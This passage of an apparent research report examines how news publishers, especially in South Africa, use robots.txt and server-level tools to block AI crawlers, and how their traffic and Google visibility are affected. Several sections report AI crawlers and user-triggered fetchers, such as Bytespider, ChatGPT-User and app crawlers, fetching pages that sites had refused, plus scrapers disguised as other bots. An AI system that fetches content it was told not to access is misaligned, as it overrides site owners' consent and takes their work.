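The share of reputable sites refusing GPTBot levelled off even sooner. It rose from 16% in September 2023 to 53% in May 2024 and was still 53% a year later. In that second year, publishers mainly added other crawlers to their files. The share refusing ClaudeBot rose from 7% to 42%. PerplexityBot, which indexes pages for the AI search company Perplexity, had been outside the ten most-refused crawlers, but 39% of sites refused it by January 2025.

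A single decision may account for several of these changes. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites switched from giving PerplexityBot partial access to refusing it completely. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that publishers follow the news about AI closely. But the sites could also have the same owner, since so many made the same change in the same month.

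The rise seems to have lasted longer among the biggest sites. In February 2024, the trade publication Press Gazette found that 61 of the 106 biggest UK and US news sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler. Tobitt's article in the same publication compares that result with BuzzStream's later figure of 79%. The increase of about 21 points is approximate because the two lists of sites differ and BuzzStream's figure covers only training crawlers.

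The South African report has only two measurements, both taken well after the rush to block AI crawlers in late 2023. It is therefore unclear whether South African publishers joined that rush and then stopped, or mostly never joined it. The rise of 0.7 percentage points between the two measurements is slow even compared with growth abroad after the rush. Between January 2024 and May 2025, the share of reputable sites abroad that blocked AI crawlers grew by about three points every five months.

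### South Africa's five most-used sites in 2023

At least one South African publisher was quick to refuse an AI crawler. The Reuters Institute's five-country test covered the five online news brands with the highest weekly reach in each country, which in South Africa were News24, SABC News, eNCA (a television news channel), the Daily Sun and BBC News. Adami checked their robots.txt files in the autumn of 2023 and found that News24 had refused GPTBot since 21 August, two weeks after OpenAI published instructions for blocking it.

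Three of the five outlets, News24, the Daily Sun and the BBC, were refusing OpenAI's crawlers. Adami did not list SABC News or eNCA among the sites that blocked. The BBC set its policy in London, and News24 and the Daily Sun are both Media24 titles, so their two refusals may reflect one company's decision.

The same test found that three of the top five sites in the UK (the BBC, the Guardian and MailOnline) blocked AI crawlers, the same number as in South Africa, while two of the five in Brazil did. Adami stresses that this was not academic research, and five sites per country are too few for a ranking. But the test has an advantage over Daily Maverick's comparison because it covers the most-used sites in each country at the same time.

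There is little newer evidence about these five sites. Press coverage of the South African report does not break down the results by title, and BuzzStream's count has newer data only for the BBC, which still refuses both training and retrieval crawlers. The IPTC's worldwide list includes only three South African titles: News24, the Mail & Guardian and Times Live. It marks News24 as "blocked", but this means the IPTC's own crawler could not retrieve the site's content. A paywall or a bot-protection service can cause that, whatever rules News24's robots.txt file now contains for AI crawlers.

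## Why small publishers block less

Whitehead writes that the sites that block are "the ones that can afford to". Adding a robots.txt rule is free, but money could still matter indirectly. It pays for staff who know that such rules exist and have time to keep them current, and it lets a publisher risk losing some visibility online. A publisher with valuable content may also block a company in the hope of selling it a licence. Any of these would lead large publishers to block more than small ones, but each calls for a different remedy.

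Wealth alone does little to predict whether a website blocks AI crawlers. According to Zyte's survey, popular South African websites of all kinds refuse AI crawlers about half as often as news sites do, although an airline can afford a web developer far more easily than a community paper can. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied websites that had stayed among the world's 100,000 most popular for two years, assuming that their owners had the skill to react to AI crawlers and content worth protecting. Only somewhat more than 10% explicitly disallowed an AI crawler. These findings suggest that a publisher needs a reason to block as well as the means.

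### Knowing that the rule exists

According to Davis, the Protocol Gap report attributes the difference in blocking between small and large publishers partly to technical expertise. Davis gives no figures for this. The competition inquiry's provisional report also mentioned lack of awareness. The closest measurement comes from another profession.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many said they would like to use it against AI crawlers, even though most did not trust AI companies to obey it. Not knowing about the file was clearly part of what had stopped these artists. Some also lacked the technical means to use it, because an artist's control over the file depends on the service that hosts their website.

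The owner of a very small news site may be in a similar position, writing the stories, selling the advertisements and maintaining the website on a cheap hosting plan. But news publishers have more reason to know about robots.txt, because anyone who works on a site's search ranking soon comes across it. About three-quarters of the South African sites have the file, though publishing software can create one without the owner opening it. The 59% figure is therefore probably too high for small publishers, but the share could still be large.

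The artists' wish to block is a weaker guide to what small publishers want. An illustrator whose style a model can imitate gains little from being in the training data, but a newspaper's publisher may want chatbots to be able to describe the paper and cite it.

South African research on newsroom skills gives the knowledge explanation some indirect support. *Navigating risks and rewards*, by Allen, Wasserman and Mbekela, found that most journalists had received little or no formal training in AI and that most news organisations had no formal AI policy. Journalists had usually started using the tools on their own initiative, and they taught themselves or learned from colleagues. Newsrooms that have not set rules for their staff's use of AI have probably not decided whether to block AI crawlers either.

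That last step is an inference, because Allen and colleagues studied how journalists use AI tools, not how publishers deal with crawlers. They also describe South African newsrooms in general, so their findings help explain why most sites have no AI rule but are less useful for explaining why small sites have fewer such rules than large ones.

Large publishers are more likely to employ someone whose job includes deciding whether to block AI crawlers. News24 has appointed a head of AI strategy, according to the Reuters Institute, a post few community papers could afford. But a small newsroom can still know a good deal about AI, as the Pondoland Times does.

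### Finding the time

Kate Skinner, who directs the Association of Independent Publishers, told the 2025 conference in Johannesburg that 44% of the association's members earn less than R100,000 (about $6,000) a month and that most run at a loss, according to the GIBS conference report. Although 83% of their content is digital, only 6% of their revenue comes from digital sources. A publisher earning R100,000 a month would therefore make R6,000 of it online, too little to pay for much of a web developer's time.

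Keeping a full set of AI rules takes time. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Known Agents, a company that analyses bot traffic, tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and that most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them. FT Strategies' advice to publishers includes measuring what crawlers cost them, separating deliberate rules from inherited ones, matching each licence to how the AI company gets the content, and scheduling the next review. A large publisher can assign somebody to that work, but at a paper with one reporter it takes time away from reporting.

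But the work of keeping a blocklist up to date cannot explain much of the South African gap, because the researchers counted a site as blocking if it blocked even one AI crawler. A publisher that blocked GPTBot in 2023 and never edited its robots.txt file again would still have counted in May 2026. Lack of time better explains why some lists are short or outdated than why others are empty.

Ownership probably matters more than upkeep. A group such as Caxton can learn about AI crawlers once and apply the decision to all its local sites. The Association of Independent Publishers has 160 publishers with 200 publications between them, so most of its members would have to do the same research for just one title. Skinner told the conference that small publishers need shared services, such as training and backups that cover several sites, and that long-term funding must now replace the initial money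 from SANEF, the editors' forum. The association could add a robots.txt template to such a service and keep it up to date, which should raise the blocking rate quickly if time is the main obstacle.

For some news providers, the website is a low priority. *South African Indie Info Providers*, a study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, draws on interviews with 18 people who publish factual information under a personal brand. Most of them rely on social media much more than on websites or newsletters, and six make no meaningful income. Someone whose audience is on TikTok has little reason to think about robots.txt. The study covers individuals, many of them freelance journalists, so it is at best a rough guide to the smallest of the 263 sites.

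Leaving a site open to crawlers can also cost a publisher money, which complicates the idea that blocking is a luxury. Deck cites a Known Agents index of more than 5,000 randomly selected websites, in which bots accounted for about 34% of page views and about 29% of those bots were AI-related. FT Strategies warns that repeated requests can overwhelm niche publishers. A publisher with a tight hosting budget has a financial reason to turn crawlers away. Cloudflare offers free blocking tools to roughly 750 journalists, independent news organisations and related non-profits, according to Day and Woolbright's *Helping protect journalists and local news from AI crawlers with Project Galileo*.

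### Fear of losing readers

The Protocol Gap report's other explanation is that some publishers depend more than others on Google and other platforms for their audiences. At the launch, Ompha Tshamano, who manages the think tank's programmes, described blocking as a business decision that the structure of the market imposes on publishers. Davis reports that some have little choice but to stay open to AI crawlers as a "strategic trade-off", whatever they think of AI companies taking their work. Skinner told the Johannesburg conference that independent publishers rely heavily on platforms such as Google.

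Dependence on Google Search is a strong reason to admit Googlebot, even for a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI Overviews. It is a much weaker reason to admit GPTBot or allow Google-Extended, because refusing them does not affect a site's place in Google Search, though it might reduce traffic in other ways. Most of the large publishers in the FT Strategies sample admit Googlebot but restrict at least one AI crawler by name. The South African count treated a site as blocking if it refused even one AI crawler, so reliance on Google Search cannot by itself explain why a site refuses none.

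Dependence on Google could still discourage blocking when combined with a mistake. A publisher that gets most of its readers from Google, and wrongly believes that blocking GPTBot would lower its search ranking, has good reason to leave its robots.txt file alone. The underlying problem in that case is a lack of knowledge, though dependence makes the mistake matter more. Clear information would solve that problem without any change in the market.

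A publisher might also hope that ChatGPT will send it readers as Google sends fewer. That is a reason to admit OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's retrieval crawler, but not a reason to admit GPTBot. FT Strategies found 23 large publishers that block GPTBot and leave OAI-SearchBot some access. A small publisher could do the same, stay in ChatGPT's search answers and still count as a blocking site.

Skinner's revenue figures make the fear of losing readers harder to interpret. If only 6% of a publisher's income is digital, a modest fall in online readership would do little immediate financial damage. But the publisher may be counting on digital income to replace print income, or may need to show advertisers and donors a large audience.

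An older finding is more consistent with concern about reach than with a lack of skill. In the Reuters Institute's 2023 count, digital-born outlets blocked OpenAI much less often than outlets with roots in print. They are about as able to edit a text file, but they have no print edition to fall back on if people stop finding them online. The count did not include small publishers, but it shows that willingness to block varies a great deal even among publishers that have the skills.

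### Having something to sell

The largest publishers can use a block to push AI companies to negotiate. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, began disallowing all bots on its consumer news sites except those on an approved list. Its chief development officer, Nolly Evans, told Deck that the change signals to outsiders that "they must negotiate and partner directly with us for content access". The Journal's list has more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, says the company will try to persuade AI companies to pay and will otherwise sue them.

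A blocking rule is a credible threat when the publisher has that archive and legal budget. The same two lines on a community paper's website are unlikely to bring an offer. Its editor may know about GPTBot, have time to block it and expect to lose no readers, but still see no point because a small publisher has less to gain from blocking.

Licensing also leads some wealthy publishers to allow AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues noticed popular websites removing their restrictions on these crawlers, probably in some cases after signing data deals, and FT Strategies found that Time and The Wall Street Journal allow crawlers from OpenAI, their licensing partner. Other publishers block crawlers despite having deals. El País blocks PerplexityBot even though the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity. Publishers can supply licensed articles through a private feed instead. Having something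 to sell is therefore loosely linked to blocking, and the link would be strongest among publishers that want a deal but do not yet have one.

At the launch, Sérgio Spagnuolo of the Journalism Relay Project gave small publishers a different reason to block AI crawlers, arguing that a robots.txt rule puts on record that the publisher did not consent to scraping. Davis adds that complainants in Canada, the US and the UK have already relied on such rules in legal complaints about scraping. A paper that earns R100,000 a month is unlikely to sue OpenAI, so it would benefit most from this record in a joint claim or collective bargaining. Irene Jay Liu of IFPIM urged media organisations to decide together which remedies to pursue.

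### Staying open by choice

Some small publishers may not want to block AI crawlers. The explanations so far are based on the assumption that most would block them if their circumstances were better. The same assumption underlies the Daily Maverick chart's description of meaningful protection as "still out of reach" for most South African news publishers.

FT Strategies identified four strategies among its large publishers. Some are open to AI crawlers, which suits publishers that rely on reach. "Closed" publishers refuse every AI crawler, which makes sense for those with premium content and readers who come to them directly. Others decide by crawler function, usually refusing crawlers used for training and admitting those used for search and answers; FT Strategies considers this the emerging default. The rest decide by content, opening everyday coverage to crawlers but closing premium sections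 and archives.

A free community paper is a good example of an open publisher, since it has no premium section to protect and sells advertising based on the size of its readership. Being named in an AI answer might also introduce it to people who have never heard of it. The Reuters Institute acknowledged in its 2023 count that some publishers actively want their journalism to appear when people use generative AI for news.

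Small publishers also block less because of their public mission. Many members of the Association of Independent Publishers serve rural areas that other media neglect, and together they publish in all of South Africa's official languages. A paper that exists to tell people when their clinic changes its hours partly achieves its purpose when a chatbot passes the news on correctly. And if reputable publishers block AI crawlers, chatbots may rely more on misinformation sites, few of which block them.

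The case for allowing AI crawlers is stronger for vernacular titles. Allen and colleagues report that AI tools struggle with isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sepedi. An isiZulu newspaper that blocks training crawlers withholds text that could improve these tools for its own readers, though it could also supply that text on agreed terms. Wahyu Dhyatmika, who chairs Indonesia's association of online media, told the Johannesburg conference that Indonesian publishers were already partners in experiments with local-language models.

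The number of South African publishers that have chosen openness is unknown. In the FT Strategies sample, 57 of the 70 publishers completely block at least one AI crawler, so at most 13 (19%) can be following the open strategy. If 19% of the 263 South African sites had made the same choice, that would be about 49 sites, or just over a quarter of the 183 that do not block. Small publishers may well choose openness more often than large ones, because reach matters more to them. But they would have to choose it at least about twice as often to account for most of the 183, and most South African news organisations have no formal AI policy.

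Commbox quotes the Brazilian report as recommending that newsrooms base their rules on their content strategy and business model, and take a clear public position "whatever their stance". Under these recommendations, a publisher can legitimately choose to welcome crawlers if it has considered the matter and says so publicly.

### Asking the publishers

A survey of whoever controls the robots.txt file at each of the 183 sites could distinguish between these explanations. It should put the same questions to staff at the 80 sites that block. If they are equally untrained, for instance, training cannot explain the difference. Groups with many titles should answer only once, or a single company's view could dominate the results. The interviewer would also need to test what people know before explaining anything.

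| Explanation | Question | Answer that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Did you know that a site can ask GPTBot to stay out? | No |
| Mistaken fear about Google | What would refusing GPTBot do to your Google ranking? | Lower it |
| Lack of time or control | Would you refuse AI crawlers if someone else wrote and updated the rules? | Yes, from someone who already knew about them |
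| Dependence on visibility | Would you refuse them if you were certain to lose no readers? | Yes |
| Nothing to gain | Would you refuse them if it made payment likely? | Yes, from someone who expects no payment now |
| Choice | Who decided to leave the site open, when and why? | A decision that the person can describe and would keep in all the cases above |

The question of whether publishers would block AI crawlers if they lost no readers by doing so matters most for the dispute over "strategic trade-offs". One publisher may stay open to protect its traffic, and another because it wants to inform as many people as possible. Both could truthfully call their policy a choice, but only the first would change it if blocking no longer put its traffic at risk.

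Answers to hypothetical questions are not very reliable, and an editor may claim a strategy rather than admit to never having thought about it. An experiment would give firmer evidence. Researchers could send a random third of the non-blocking publishers a plain explanation of AI crawlers, send another third the same explanation with a ready-made set of rules, and send the rest nothing. Six months later they would check the robots.txt files again. If blocking rose in both groups that received the explanation, that would point to lack of knowledge. If it rose only among those given the rules, that would point to lack of time or skill. If neither group changed, the likelier reasons would be dependence, choice or having nothing to gain.

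Part of this may happen anyway, because the competition inquiry's remedies require companies including Google and OpenAI to train publishers to use AI controls. The researchers' May 2026 count could serve as a baseline if they also record which publishers attend the training.

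## Whether AI crawlers obey, and what stops those that do not

At the launch of the Protocol Gap report, Michael Markovitz called robots.txt "a kind of yes/no gate" and concluded that "in that sense, every South African publisher is exposed", according to Davis. The headline of GIBS's notice on Bizcommunity describes "most" news sites as exposed. Which word is right depends on whether crawlers obey robots.txt, since the 80 or so sites that refuse an AI crawler have some protection only if crawlers comply, and are otherwise no safer than the other 183. Markovitz is right that a robots.txt file can't physically keep a crawler out, but that doesn't show how often crawlers ignore one.

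### Watching crawlers on test sites

The most careful test comes from Liu and colleagues, who also ran the survey of artists. They built two websites with basic text, images and links. One site's robots.txt file refused all crawlers with an asterisk rule, and the other's refused each AI crawler by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled so that crawlers would find them, and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025. They identified visitors by user agent and checked the requests' IP addresses.

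Nine AI crawlers visited the sites without the researchers prompting them. In November 2024, the researchers also asked ChatGPT, Meta's AI assistant and leading third-party apps in ChatGPT's store to open pages on the sites. The third-party apps use crawlers run by other companies.

| Crawler | Operator | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Obeyed |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | Obeyed |
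| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Read robots.txt, then fetched pages anyway |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Obeyed when the researchers triggered it, but made one unexplained visit without reading the file |
| 23 crawlers behind ChatGPT apps | Various | One obeyed, 20 never requested the file, and two failed to read it properly or consistently |

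Of the training crawlers that visited, only ByteDance's disobeyed robots.txt. Most of the artists in the survey expected worse compliance. The crawlers used by the apps complied far less. A publisher that blocks every OpenAI crawler by name in robots.txt still hasn't listed any of these app crawlers.

The test has gaps. Of the 21 crawlers the researchers tracked, 12, including PerplexityBot, never made an uninvited visit. A crawler disguised as an ordinary reader would not have shown up as an AI crawler. And the test site had only a few pages of basic text, so a company that breaks the rules only for more valuable material, such as a newspaper's, could have passed.

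### Pages fetched for a user

The evidence on ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, is mixed. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues set up a server, closed one directory to ChatGPT-User, and then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server's log for 28 March 2025 shows ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page.

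Four months earlier, the same crawler had complied in Liu and colleagues' test. OpenAI may have since changed its behaviour, or the crawler may have handled a closed directory differently from a closed site. Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five websites that refused ChatGPT-User, and it answered between 36% and 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site. They count this as a violation too, but it is weaker evidence than the log because ChatGPT could have found some of the same facts elsewhere.

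When Cui and colleagues did their research, OpenAI's documentation said that website owners could use robots.txt to opt out of visits by ChatGPT-User. By August 2026 it warned that the rules may not apply, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, so a visit to a refused page no longer contradicts the documentation. OpenAI reasons that a visit requested by a user is more like a person clicking a link than a crawler sweeping a site, according to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*. Anthropic's documentation, by contrast, says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. Liu and colleagues note that Perplexity and Meta each acknowledge having a crawler for user requests that ignores the file.

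### Counting visits to publishers' sites

TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, reports much more disobedience. According to Digiday, it found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the fourth quarter of 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules, up from 3.3% a year earlier. FIPP's *State of the Bots* reports that the share had reached about 13% by the end of March 2025, and that TollBit counted more than 26 million such scrapes that month. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) puts the second-quarter share at 13.26%.

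TollBit has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells publishers analytics that show which bots visit, a paywall that turns bots away unless they pay, and tools for setting prices. The more often crawlers ignore robots.txt, the stronger the case for buying those products. The data also come from TollBit's own customers, more than 2,000 publisher sites by mid-2025, which probably worry about scraping more than most publishers do. The count may still be right, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

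The latest edition, TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), covers the first half of 2026 and includes a section on bypassing robots.txt. TollBit found that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe reached pages that sites had told them not to visit, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). ChatGPT's fetcher did so most widely. The 15% is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because it covers only one region and one kind of bot, and it is a share of agents, whereas the 30% is a share of scrapes by all AI bots.

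### Why the two results are compatible

Liu and colleagues counted crawlers, while TollBit counted visits. Even if nine out of ten companies obey, the other one can account for a large share of the visits if its crawler is active enough.

Timing also explains much of the disagreement between the two sources. The controlled test began in September 2024, and TollBit found that nearly 97% of scrapes in the last quarter of that year broke no rule. The sources roughly agree about that period and differ because of TollBit's later findings.

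Some of the later rise probably reflects AI companies changing what they fetch. Training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by retrieval bots rose by around 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, which also draws on TollBit's data. Fetchers that act for users are the most likely to ignore the file, so their growth would raise the overall share even if no company changed its policy.

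The share of AI visits that break a rule can also rise because more publishers refuse crawlers, even if no crawler behaves any worse. Suppose 100 news sites would each get 100 AI visits a day, 90 from crawlers that obey and 10 from crawlers that don't. If 50 sites refuse all AI crawlers, the crawlers that obey make 4,500 visits, all to sites that are still open. The others make 1,000 visits, 500 of them to sites that refused, so about 9% of all visits break a rule. If 80 sites refuse, the crawlers that obey make only 1,800 visits. The others still make 1,000, but 800 of them are now to sites that refused, so the share rises to about 29%.

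In that second case, the rules stopped 7,200 (90%) of the 8,000 visits that the refusing sites would otherwise have had. TollBit's 30% is therefore not the chance that a rule will fail. Calculating that chance requires knowing how many visits the rules prevented, and prevented visits leave almost no trace in a log.

TollBit may also undercount scrapers, because it can only count bots that it recognises and may miss those that pass as human readers. A visitor identified as GPTBot may be another bot using that name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite earlier research that attributed some apparent disobedience to such spoofing.

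### How a server turns a crawler away

A publisher can actively block crawlers on its own server or through a network provider such as Cloudflare, which receives each request before it reaches the server. Either way, the system has to recognise the crawler first.

The simplest method is to check the user agent name sent with each request and refuse any on a list. A crawler can get past this by giving another name, so better systems also check the internet address. Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Common Crawl published their crawlers' addresses, while Anthropic and ByteDance did not. A server can use published addresses to tell the real GPTBot from an impostor. The most advanced systems examine technical details of the visitor's software and look for behaviour that is unlikely in a human reader, such as opening hundreds of articles a minute.

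A server that recognises a crawler can return an error, set a puzzle meant to be easy only for people, or serve fake pages. The usual error is 403, or "forbidden". In September 2026, 23.8% of the crawler requests in Cloudflare's public data received a 403, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026).

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured how common this blocking is on news sites. They requested the homepages of reputable outlets under a name of their own, then as ClaudeBot and as Anthropic-AI, an older name associated with Anthropic. They counted a site as blocking if only the AI name got an error or a very different page. Of about 2,860 sites, 24.8% blocked ClaudeBot, 18.0% blocked Anthropic-AI and 16.9% blocked both. These figures are probably too low for AI crawlers in general, because the test could not detect blocking by IP address and did not include other companies'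 crawler names.

Of the 486 sites that blocked both names, about 250 had no robots.txt rule fully refusing either. A count like the South African one would miss those that did not refuse another AI crawler by name. If the same proportion held among the 263 South African sites, about 23 would be blocking Anthropic's crawlers without saying so in robots.txt. The true number could be much lower, since the sample is mostly better-known English-language outlets.

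Editors don't decide all of this blocking. Misinformation sites hardly ever refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt, yet 25.6% of them actively blocked ClaudeBot, a slightly higher share than among reputable sites. Most likely, hosting companies and security services do much of the blocking on their customers' behalf. Liu and colleagues found that one host, Weebly, blocked ClaudeBot and Bytespider on the sites it ran.

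A publisher can also wrongly believe that it is actively blocking AI crawlers. Squarespace, another website host, offers a button and tells customers that turning it on will prevent their site from being scanned to train AI models. Liu and colleagues found that the button only adds rules to robots.txt.

### Where active blocking fails

The biggest gap in server-level blocking is Google. A publisher that blocks Googlebot at the server loses its place in Google Search, and a server can't block Google-Extended, which is only a name used in robots.txt. A publisher that wants to refuse Gemini and stay in search therefore has to trust Google to obey robots.txt.

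In the data behind Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*, Googlebot reached about 1.76 times as many different pages as GPTBot and about 167 times as many as PerplexityBot, and publishers were far less likely to refuse Googlebot than to refuse other crawlers. Cloudflare sells blocking tools and wants Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so it has reason to stress the problem. But Davis reports that the Protocol Gap report describes the same problem.

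Blocking lists also have gaps that customers may not know about. When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's one-click feature for blocking AI bots, it stopped 17 AI user agents but let through Applebot and OAI-SearchBot. Cloudflare did not publish the list, so the researchers worked it out by sending requests to their own site under about 600 user agent names.

Scrapers that hide their identity are even harder to stop. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. told an industry event in May 2026 that some companies don't disclose who they are and resell what they take, Digiday reports. Blocking makes their work slower and more expensive, and Van Kirk argues that this alone is worthwhile because it cuts their profit margin. But blocking does not make the articles unreachable, and it does not protect copies that someone has put on another website.

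### Cloudflare's defaults and free tools

Few website owners turn on a protection they have to find themselves. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues could determine the setting on 1,875 of the most popular sites that used Cloudflare, and only 107 (5.7%) had turned on AI blocking. Cloudflare's July 2025 decision to block AI crawlers by default could therefore do more for small sites than advising their owners would.

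Screaming Frog's *Out of Cite* estimates that Cloudflare hosts around a fifth of the internet. It says Cloudflare's July 2025 change lets publishers block AI bots automatically, and that an option to charge the bots will come later. A newspaper that was already a Cloudflare customer should check its settings, because the block may not be switched on. The change does nothing for sites that don't use Cloudflare.

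Publishers were already increasingly blocking or redirecting AI bots before the default. TollBit's 2025 report found that the number of sites doing so had risen 336% over the previous year, which TollBit attributed to wider use of bot detection.

Project Galileo, Cloudflare's free protection programme for civic groups, is probably the most useful offer for news organisations with no budget. Day and Woolbright explain that its news participants now get two services. Bot Management uses machine learning to separate harmful bots from useful ones such as search crawlers. AI Crawl Control shows a publisher which AI companies' crawlers are visiting and which pages they take, and lets it allow or block each one separately. A community paper could block training crawlers but allow those that might send it readers.

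The programme has more than 3,000 participants of all kinds in 125 countries. But a South African publisher would have to know about it and apply, which the publishers least aware of AI crawlers are least likely to do.

### Admitting only approved crawlers

In May 2026 Reuters and Time began refusing all AI bots except those on an approved list, as The Atlantic and People Inc. had already done.

Time admits about 70 bots, including crawlers from the big AI companies and the automated systems that keep its own site running. Reuters wants a licence, traffic, advertising revenue or a function the site needs in return for admitting each bot. It admits some bots from Amazon and Google, as well as ChatGPT's user agent. Josh London, who runs the Reuters division responsible, told Digiday that site traffic had not fallen since the change.

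Reuters publishes its list through robots.txt, so crawlers can ignore it as they can any other rule in the file. The list also sets a default for crawlers that are not yet known and gives Reuters a public benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping. For enforcement, Reuters uses monitoring tools and blocks crawlers at the server. Alphonse Hardel of Reuters says that serving fewer bots saves almost enough to pay for the blocking service.

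Small publishers would find this hard to copy. Reuters monitored its bot traffic for two years before deciding which bots it could refuse without losing revenue. Even People Inc. briefly broke its email distribution when it switched, because it had forgotten that email services check links automatically. A community paper that put `Disallow: /` under `User-agent: *` and forgot to list Bingbot as an exception would be asking Microsoft's search engine not to crawl its site, and might not notice for months.

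### A rule with nothing behind it

For a small South African site with no active blocking, a robots.txt rule is still worth having against training crawlers that identify themselves. Based on the controlled test, GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and CCBot will probably all stop collecting the site's articles if the rule names them.

Publishers can easily forget CCBot because Common Crawl, which runs it, is not an AI company. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's crawler conflicted with its rules for CCBot. If a publisher blocks OpenAI's crawlers but allows CCBot, its articles may still end up in a training set.

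The rule does not affect articles that companies collected before it existed. Cui and colleagues tested whether AI models could reproduce sentences from sites that refuse AI crawlers, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to reproducing 112 of 1,796. They see this as a possible sign that the companies had used refused content. But all the sentences dated from before 10 May 2023, about three months before OpenAI told publishers how to refuse GPTBot, and the prompts for the commercial models included words from the sentence the model was supposed to reproduce. The result is better evidence that sites refused too late than that crawlers ignored their refusals.

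The small site has no defence against Bytespider, most of the crawlers behind ChatGPT apps, or any scraper in disguise. It may also be unable to stop ChatGPT from opening an article when a user asks about it. For a local paper, this could be a more serious loss than being used for training, because its value lies in this week's news and training sets are mostly old text. The rule does leave a dated record that the site refused access, which may have some legal use.

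Markovitz's "every" therefore holds for scrapers that ignore the rules, but "most" is closer to the truth for the large companies' training crawlers. A publisher can check its server logs to see which of these crawlers visit its site. In TechCentral's *Before SA publishers can price AI, they need to see it* (2026), the vendor HoneyLog argues that South African publishers need this data before they can agree a fair licensing deal. HoneyLog has a commercial interest in this argument, but a basic check requires no new product. If the logs still show GPTBot fetching articles more than a day after the publisher disallowed it, either the rule contains a mistake or the visitor is ignoring it and may not be GPTBot.

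## What blocking does to a news site's traffic and income

Even when crawlers obey a block, a publisher can lose money if the block also keeps readers away. The risk looks greatest with Google, because Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews. According to Davis, the Protocol Gap report warns that publishers who want to stay out of AI Overviews may have to take their pages out of ordinary Google Search too.

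The warning was out of date by the time the report appeared. On 31 August 2026, the day before the report's release, Google extended to all websites a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews but leaves it in ordinary search. The choice is easier now, but it still has drawbacks that few people have tried to measure.

### Leaving AI Overviews without leaving Google

Refusing Google-Extended has no effect on Search, as Google confirms, and so doesn't keep a site out of AI Overviews.

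Until this year, publishers who wanted to leave AI Overviews had to use older controls that limit what Google shows from a page. Google's *AI features and your website* lists four: `nosnippet` removes the preview text under a search result, `max-snippet` shortens it, `data-nosnippet` withholds marked passages from it, and `noindex` removes the page from Search altogether. Google links to a page in an AI Overview only if it is allowed to show that page with a preview, so `nosnippet` keeps the page out. In May, a publisher could therefore already leave AI Overviews and stay in the ordinary results, but only by giving up its preview text, which probably reduces clicks.

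The new setting, the Search generative AI control, removes that penalty. Owners find it in Search Console, Google's service for tracking how their sites perform in search. Sites are included by default. If an owner opts out, Google stops linking to the site in its AI search features and stops using its articles in AI answers, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. The change generally takes a few days.

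| Setting | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow Google-Extended | No change | Site can still appear |
| Exclude the site in the Search generative AI control | No effect on ranking, according to Google | Site does not appear |
| `nosnippet` | Page appears without preview text | Page does not appear |
| `noindex` | Page does not appear | Page does not appear |

The new control does not cover training, so a publisher that wants to refuse both uses has to exclude its site in Search Console and disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt.

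Google built its Search Console AI opt-out under pressure from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt out* reports that in February a senior Google executive called it a "huge engineering project", because the pages had to stay indexed and ranked as before. By June the CMA had made the opt-out a binding requirement, and Google announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was testing it with some British sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quotes Google's later note that the control had reached "all websites worldwide" as of 31 August, and Schwartz (2026) reported the same rollout in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*. Google's note makes no exception for South Africa, so publishers there should have the control too.

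### What an excluded site gives up

A site excluded from AI answers loses the visits that links in those answers would have brought. Google says people who click through from results with AI Overviews tend to spend longer on the site, but gives no figures.

News sites that opt out of Google's AI search features may also lose some links in Top Stories, Google's row of current news links. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that Top Stories has begun to appear inside AI Overviews, according to NewzDash, which sells tracking of news visibility to publishers. Google promises that opting out won't affect results outside its AI features, but that promise may not cover Top Stories links inside an AI Overview. Google has not confirmed how it treats those links.

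Exclusion also doesn't remove the AI Overview, because Google can still write one from other sites' articles. A publisher that withdraws its article on a big national story may lose its link and still lose readers to the summary. A community paper with a story nobody else has covered is in a stronger position, because its withdrawal leaves Google with much less to summarise.

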